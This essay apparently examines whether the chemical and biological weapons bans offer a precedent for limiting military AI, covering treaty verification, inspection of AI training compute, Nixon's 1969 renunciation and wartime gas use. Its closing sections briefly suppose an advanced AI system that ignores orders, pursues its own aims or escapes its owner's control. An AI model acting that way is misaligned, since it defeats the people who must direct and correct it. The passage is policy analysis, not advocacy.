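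In July 2025, Ukraine asked the OPCW's governing body to set up an investigation into Russia's alleged use of banned toxic munitions on the battlefield. The request came after Dutch and German intelligence agencies said they had evidence of widespread use. According to a Reuters report reprinted in CBW Magazine (2025), Arias promised closer monitoring along the front. The think tank FDD (2026) complains that Russia has faced no meaningful penalties through the OPCW. Members did deny Russia a seat on the Executive Council in 2023, but that is a minor penalty for a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

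Plant visits and stockpile counts could not rule out poisonings, because a poisoning takes so little of an agent. Preparations for large-scale chemical war are easier to notice, but Syria still hid dozens of bombs and rockets.

### The BWC talks in 2025 and 2026

BWC members put verification back on their agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The United States seemed to go further in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC and pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust.

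An AI system might help analysts identify laboratories that deserve a closer look by comparing scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and the annual reports, but it would not give anyone the right to enter them. A government could also give the system false records or withhold the true ones. AI is therefore a poor substitute for inspectors, though it might make them more efficient if the BWC had any.

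More than a year later, the proposal had not produced a working system for the BWC. The working group's December 2025 session ended without a final report (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)). When delegates returned to the text in August 2026, the United States questioned whether to call any future verification arrangements "legally-binding". CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, describes other disputes over export restrictions and who could pay into a fund for technical help. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions, and any member can block it because the group decides by consensus.

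By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93 per cent of the text. Agreement was less close than this suggests, because members can withdraw their support for every paragraph if they don't accept the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

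The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, leaving delegates five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain and that the BWC still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

Even a successful session would not create inspectors. The draft would set up one body to advise on science and another to promote peaceful cooperation, but it would leave verification to a further working group. That group's members would still have to agree on what it may discuss and whether the result could be binding. They would be roughly where they were in the early 1990s, after the VEREX study and before negotiations on a protocol.

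Guthrie reports that some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks but would not help with checking laboratories.

### What inspectors could see of AI

AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because training the largest models requires a great deal of equipment. A laboratory can grow microbes in an ordinary building, but a large training run needs many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town, and may last for months.

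Mark Daley, a Canadian computer scientist, accepted in August 2026 that outsiders can see large training runs, but he doubted that this would keep AI civilian. The same cluster of chips can do civilian and military work, and monitoring it closely enough to tell which would reveal more secrets. His argument resembles Vaynman and Volpe's but focuses on computing power, which seems to be the easiest part of AI to inspect.

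Applying the CWC's steps to AI shows where Daley's objection matters most. These equivalents are illustrations, and no treaty provides for them.

| Step in the CWC | Possible equivalent for AI | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States list large data centres and their chips | Who owns the computing power and how much there is | What the chips are for |
| Routine inspection | Inspectors count chips and check electricity use and records of large jobs | Whether a training run matches its declaration | What users later do with the model |
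| Watching destruction | Inspectors watch an owner delete a banned model | That one copy has gone | Copies elsewhere |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a suspected secret data centre | Whether it exists and how large it is | Its past work, if the owner has erased the records |

The first two rows could support a useful agreement. If states wanted to limit the size of training runs, or know when a rival started a very large one, inspectors could learn a lot from chips and electricity. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a more exact check in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a record of the model they were training, and the owner would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would test whether the records on a sample of chips matched the log. They would also need to track chip sales, so that nobody could build a second cluster in secret.

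A well-designed check might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without showing inspectors the finished model or the data used to train it, somewhat like the chemist's instrument that gives only a yes-or-no result. This could weaken Daley's objection about secrets, provided the agreement was about size.

Inspecting training runs would not help much with an agreement about what AI may be used for, because a training run contains no telltale ingredient like a nerve agent. Inspectors could look for obviously military data, but an army could add that data later in a separate, much smaller run. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine ever smaller runs, most of which would belong to companies and universities that had nothing to do with weapons.

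Monitoring of training also stops when military use begins. Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare what it bought with what it made, sold and kept, and a large shortfall needs an explanation. Copying a model to a military network creates no shortfall, because the original stays in the data centre. The army may also be able to run the copy on machines too small for the agreement to cover.

An agreement could extend monitoring to the large data centres where armed forces run their models. Inspectors might see that the chips were busy, and perhaps tell whether they were training a model or answering requests. But they would have to read the requests to learn whether an officer had asked for a supply schedule or a list of targets, and few armies would let a rival do that. The CWC lets a host log off its computers before a challenge inspection, but inspectors checking for military use of AI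 would need to examine the computers.

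## Whether the bans held because of a norm or because the weapons were of little use

Most states have complied with the BWC for half a century without inspectors, and no member of the CWC has ever requested a challenge inspection, so fear of inspectors can't be the main reason the bans have held. Tegmark and other campaigners credit stigma and hope a similar stigma could keep AI out of weapons. The rival explanation is that armies had little use for disease or poison. If so, members gave up almost nothing by accepting the bans, which makes the bans a poor precedent for restricting a technology that armies want.

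### A taboo or a poor weapon

*The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, by the political scientist Richard Price, traces the moral arguments against gas from the Hague peace conferences at the turn of the twentieth century to the CWC, with case studies of wars from 1914 to 1991. His 1995 article *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* asks why, of the countless weapons people have invented, this one acquired a stigma of illegitimacy. His answer depends on what people came to believe about gas. Price and Tannenwald make a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Norms and Deterrence*. They accept that states fear retaliation, but think this fear can't by itself explain why states have held back from using chemical or nuclear weapons.

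In ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on his blog, the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that the leading armies gave up gas because it doesn't suit the way they fight, not because "civilised" nations had become too moral for it, as he learned at school. Since the world wars, well-trained armies have survived modern firepower by hiding and spreading out, and they attack by moving faster than the enemy can respond. Lingering gas contaminates ground that the attacker's own troops want to cross. A mask and suit to protect a soldier from gas also cost only roughly $500, less than a rifle, while nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Casualty figures from the First World War suggest that a ton of high explosive did more harm than a ton of gas.

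Devereaux's argument depends on whether gas does a job better than whatever an army would otherwise fire. It almost never does for an army with guided missiles, but it may for a badly equipped army besieging people who have no masks.

His best evidence is how governments treat other weapons that campaigners call immoral. The United States and Russia refused to join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, weapons they expect to need, but got rid of their chemical stockpiles and the factories that could have quickly replaced them. Since he wrote, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

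These weapons differ in stigma as well as usefulness, so the comparison is flawed. People have objected to poison for centuries, but the international campaign against landmines began only in the 1990s. Devereaux also discounts the countries that gave up landmines, saying that most of them don't expect to fight or can rely on an ally's weapons. That is true of many, but this reasoning makes it hard for any country's restraint to count as evidence against his argument.

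Fear of retaliation complicates both explanations. The best evidence for a taboo would come from a state that had the weapon, stood to gain from using it, had no reason to fear retaliation in kind, and still refused to use it, but there are very few candidates for such a case.

### Nixon's decision of 1969

President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is the best-documented case, because most of the secret papers are now public. In 1968 about 3,000 sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test went wrong. Television journalists and members of Congress began asking what else the Army was doing. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) begins with a memo of 30 April 1969 from the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who expected more criticism and asked Henry Kissinger for a review. Kissinger ordered one in May.

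The National Security Council staff, summarising the results for a meeting on 30 October, concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine, a reply in kind would come too late, and after a nuclear exchange they would probably be redundant. Weapons that only made people ill offered no significant advantage, except perhaps against an unprepared enemy who couldn't hit back. Keeping a full biological capability would have "unacceptable" political consequences, with no military benefit to offset them. Every agency opposed that option, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

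The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the chemical and biological programmes so that the United States could answer a Soviet attack without using nuclear weapons. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, was the only one to defend the biological programme when the council met on 18 November. A week later Nixon announced his decision, and Time's *Defense* reported that he had "rebuffed the generals' argument" about matching the Soviet Union. The services had been less keen to buy the weapons. Meselson told Statecraft that the Army had measured the effects of one disease on hundreds of volunteers, who were then treated, but that as far as he knew the Air Force still didn't want the weapon.

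The same review covered lethal chemical weapons and tear gas, so it is possible to compare how Nixon treated each.

| Weapon | Military value, according to the review | Political cost, according to the review | Nixon's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | None clearly defined | Unacceptable | Renounce them and destroy the stocks |
| Lethal chemical | A way to answer a chemical attack in kind | Prohibitive if the United States declared it might use them first | Keep them for retaliation |
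| Tear gas | Reduced American casualties in Vietnam | Many countries thought its unrestricted use broke the Geneva Protocol | Keep using it |

Stigma alone can't easily explain these choices. Nerve gas had killed the sheep and caused the scandal, yet Nixon kept nerve gas and gave up the weapons his advisers thought useless. Tear gas drew foreign criticism, but American troops kept using it.

Officials did take stigma seriously. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the review's full report, drew a firm distinction between biological and chemical weapons. Nixon's formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), abolished the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". Laird had been telling his staff since the summer to stop using it, according to the list of documents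 in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. He valued chemical weapons but not biological ones, and worried that opposition to germ warfare would spread to chemical weapons.

Nixon's public reasons for giving up biological weapons were that they were unpredictable and could cause global epidemics. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on biological and chemical weapons, calls these claims "demonstrably false" in *Biological warfare*, his review of Ed Regis's book *The Biology of Doom* in Issues in Science and Technology. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably, and the diseases in the American arsenal did not spread from person to person. He suggests that Nixon was misleading other countries into thinking the weapons weren't worth having, because American planners feared that poorer states would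 adopt them as a "poor man's atomic bomb".

The secret summary also called the weapons unreliable and hard to control, so officials weren't saying this only for foreign audiences. Tucker could be right about the trials and the officials right about the weapons' low value, since a weapon that can devastate a city adds little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. It could be worth a great deal to a country with none, which gave the United States a selfish reason to discourage everyone else from having biological weapons.

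Public opinion also mattered. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged him to publicise the decision widely to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Nixon told the council that public relations were very important, and afterwards had Kissinger tell White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved as much. Tucker thinks Nixon may also have hoped to deflect criticism of the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Tucker's later article *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) emphasises the television reports of early 1969 and the influence of scientists who advised the White House.

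Without pressure from his critics, Nixon might never have reviewed the programme. But he could satisfy them easily because almost none of his advisers wanted biological weapons. If Laird had defended these weapons as firmly as he defended chemical ones, Nixon would probably have kept them.

The decision on toxins three months later is better evidence for a norm. Meselson says the paper that persuaded Nixon contained no argument about military usefulness, and that its decisive passage was about the president's credibility. But the stakes were low here too. Wampler's documents show that the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins was worth further research, and by Meselson's account Kissinger said nobody cared about toxins anyway.

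At least some officials in Washington saw a use for biological weapons. Senate investigators discovered in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small secret stock of biological agents and toxins after Nixon ordered their destruction. The agency had earlier stored such agents for possible assassinations, for which nuclear weapons could not substitute.

### Who used gas, and against whom

The norm against chemical weapons did not prevent the first large-scale use of gas. Most people already considered chemical weapons immoral on the eve of the First World War, according to NDU Press (2020), and the Hague declaration of 1899 had restricted them. But commanders on both sides were searching for a way out of the trenches, and Germany used gas in 1915 once it thought the weapon might help it win.

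The main powers in the Second World War stockpiled gas, and Britain gave masks to its civilians, but no army used gas systematically on the European battlefields. Devereaux doubts that fear of escalation explains this, because both sides were already bombing cities and fighting for survival. He finds it hard to believe that Stalin would have held back from gassing the Germans outside Moscow if he had thought it would stop them.

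The Normandy landings are difficult to reconcile with the view that gas went unused because it was of little use. By 1944 Germany had large stocks of nerve agents, which the Allies didn't know existed, and the landing troops were almost defenceless against gas, according to AirVectors' *A History Of Chemical Warfare*. Armies packed onto beaches are a much better target for gas than armies on the move. *A History Of Chemical Warfare* mentions Hitler's distaste for gas, which had injured him in the previous war, but puts more weight on each side's misunderstanding of the other. German leaders assumed that the Allies had nerve agents too, and Allied bombers could reach any German city.

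The Nazi government murdered millions of people, many of them with gas, in its extermination camps, so its restraint on the battlefield can hardly have come from a general moral objection to poison. The European case suggests that fear of retaliation was important, but we can't tell from it how much the taboo or doubts about gas's effectiveness also contributed.

The war against Japan comes closer to the ideal test. President Roosevelt declared in 1943 that the United States would use gas only if its enemies used it first. American troops then took heavy casualties fighting Japanese soldiers dug into island caves, where gas might well have helped, and Japan had little ability to retaliate against American cities. This is probably the strongest wartime evidence for the taboo, but it isn't conclusive, because Japan had already used gas in China and could have used more against America's allies.

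After 1918, the victims of gas were usually people who couldn't retaliate with it. Zach Dorfman said in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018) that great powers stopped using gas on one another but continued to attack weaker opponents with it. He concluded that "the weaker you were", the likelier another state was to gas you. Italy's war in Ethiopia, one of Price's cases, fits this pattern. Either the retaliation or the usefulness explanation would account for the pattern in almost any war, because a weak opponent often has neither gas to retaliate with nor masks for protection.

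In the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988, Iraq turned to gas after its attempt at a war of movement failed. It used gas first to stop mass infantry attacks and later to clear the way for its own. Some Iranian units didn't even have enough rifles, let alone protective equipment. Iraq had long been a party to the Geneva Protocol, but it broke the norm when it needed help on the battlefield and its enemy was vulnerable. Iran mostly didn't reply in kind, but this is weak evidence for the taboo because Iran had little gas for most of the war.

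Iraq's behaviour in 1991 is more informative. Saddam Hussein still had chemical weapons when an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait, but did not use them. The norm and the ruler were the same as in the 1980s, when Iraq did use them, but the enemy was different. The coalition's soldiers had masks and moved quickly, and several of its members had nuclear weapons. By Devereaux's figures, coalition forces lost 292 soldiers and killed more than 25,000. The contrast with the 1980s suggests that the taboo did little to restrain Saddam, but it doesn't show whether he held back because he feared retaliation or because gas was unlikely to work well against such an army.

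Accounts of the August 2013 gas attack on Ghouta, Syria, support both explanations. According to *Chemical weapons and war* in Engelsberg Ideas, Assad was close to defeat and the attack stopped the rebels. If so, gas had considerable military value for him. Devereaux finds it unsurprising that gas was valuable to a weak army like Assad's, because the alternative was often a barrel packed with explosives and scrap metal.

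Price (2013) argued a few weeks after the attack that it was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides denied using gas, which implied that neither thought it could use it openly and still pass as a legitimate government. Syria then joined the CWC. But Assad kept some of his weapons, and his forces used gas again. His lies show that the norm affected what he could admit to but did not stop him from using gas.

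The norm is easier to see in how other countries reacted. Assad's conventional weapons killed far more people than his gas did, but his use of gas brought the United States close to launching air strikes in 2013. Usefulness alone can't explain that difference. Devereaux himself accepts that a government more dependent on foreign support might have decided against gas. The stigma can therefore restrain even a government that doesn't share it, if other states are willing to punish the use of gas.

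### The Soviet Union saw value in biological weapons

The Soviet Biopreparat programme is the biggest problem for the view that states simply gave up weapons they didn't need. American officials saw almost no use for biological weapons, but Soviet officials, who also had a vast nuclear arsenal, expanded their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

Devereaux could reply that governments can spend heavily on a bad weapon, that the programme never produced one the Soviet Union found reason to use, and that many senior officers had thought it pointless. Some of its supporters wanted money for civilian science or feared that the Americans were cheating. But Devereaux would then be conceding that military value is a matter of judgement and politics, so two similar powers can reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. A ban is therefore unsafe if it relies on every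 major power continuing to find the weapon useless.

Soviet policy on chemical weapons was closer to what Devereaux would expect. Planners intended to use gas where they were short of tactical nuclear weapons, but they seem to have lost interest during the 1980s, even though tension with NATO was high for part of that decade. Devereaux infers that they had come to doubt that gas was effective.

The BWC did not stop the Soviet programme, but it could still have influenced other governments. Statecraft reports that a former Soviet negotiator explained to Meselson how an unverified treaty can help. The negotiator described a committee discussing whether to build biological weapons. The generals are in favour, and there are no inspectors to worry about, but someone from the foreign ministry asks what will happen to other negotiations if the secret gets out and the head of state turns out to have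 lied. That concern may be enough to stop the committee if the weapons offer only a small advantage, though it evidently wasn't enough in Moscow in 1971.

Tucker also thinks many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not helped to discredit them. He believes revulsion against poison and disease is a key reason they have rarely been used. Regis, whose book Tucker was reviewing, thought they were just bad weapons, because they are slow and invisible and so make no display of force. Tucker replied that their invisibility might make them more frightening.

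The two explanations together fit the cases better than either does alone. The norm restrained states most when they expected little from the weapons, and it mattered less to governments that were desperate or thought they had found a real advantage. The major powers could accept the bans because the weapons were of little use to them. Stigma then made it harder to change course, which could mean building new factories and explaining them to allies. Devereaux warns that if somebody developed a gas that defeated modern protection, chemical warfare would "come screaming back". The norm would probably slow that return, but the record from 1915 to Syria gives little reason to trust it to prevent one.

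### What AI is worth to armed forces

If the bans held because the weapons had little military value, they are a weak precedent for general-purpose AI. Devereaux's test is to compare a weapon with what the army would use instead. Armies could use high explosive instead of gas, and it was usually better. Without an AI model to translate intercepted messages, an army would have to rely on a limited number of trained linguists, who take longer. Similar comparisons apply to planning supplies or searching satellite images.

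AI also suits the armies that had least use for gas. These armies rely on good information and quick decisions to act before the enemy can respond. Gas hinders that kind of war, whereas software that helps them understand reports and plan moves faster supports it. There is also no equivalent of the $500 mask and suit that would cancel most of the advantage an enemy gains from better planning.

Armed forces and security agencies already use general-purpose AI, including the commercial model Claude at the US nuclear weapons agency and Maven in the war with Iran. The strike on the school in Minab is a warning that relying on these systems can go terribly wrong. Gas achieved less than armies hoped in 1915, and some uses of AI may disappoint too. It is less likely that all of them will, because general-purpose AI does many different jobs.

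Cyber operations provide more direct evidence of what the newest models can do. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that new models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. A real military network, with staff watching for intruders, would be harder to penetrate. Even so, no intelligence service would conclude from that result that the technology had "no clearly defined military utility".

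Software is also cheap to copy, which revives the American fear of a poor man's atomic bomb and gives powerful states some reason to stop such capabilities from spreading. But when the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it could still rely on its nuclear arsenal. It has no comparable substitute for AI in cyber operations, where its defenders need much the same capability as attackers. Governments in that position are more likely to restrict others' access to the capability than to give it up themselves.

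### Whether fear of losing control could change this

Advocates of a ban can reply that the most advanced AI may be less useful to states than it appears, because its owners might lose control of it. The 1969 review offers some support for this, since poor control was one of the reasons officials gave for seeing little use in biological weapons. Commanders generally dislike weapons whose effects they can't predict, and one who thought an AI system might ignore orders or pursue its own aims would have good reason not to connect it to weapons. If all the major powers came to think this way, they could agree on limits out of self-interest, without needing a strong taboo first.

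Such an agreement is easiest to imagine for a few decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic and automation offers little benefit. The United States and China have already committed to keeping humans in control of one such decision, the launch of nuclear weapons. A model that translates documents or plans fuel deliveries is much less likely to cause a catastrophe, so the same fear would not lead states to restrict most military uses of AI.

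A government that fears losing control of an AI system may still believe that losing a war would be worse, particularly if it suspects that a rival has already taken the risk. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about germs even though scientists had studied their dangers for decades. Leaders today would have to agree about systems that nobody has yet built, and keep agreeing even as better ways to control them made military use more attractive.

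If the danger is that AI could escape its owner's control, keeping it out of the army isn't enough, because it would be dangerous in a university or a company too. A government that took this danger seriously would want to stop anyone from building such a system, including the open civilian project that the comparison with biology and chemistry was supposed to protect.
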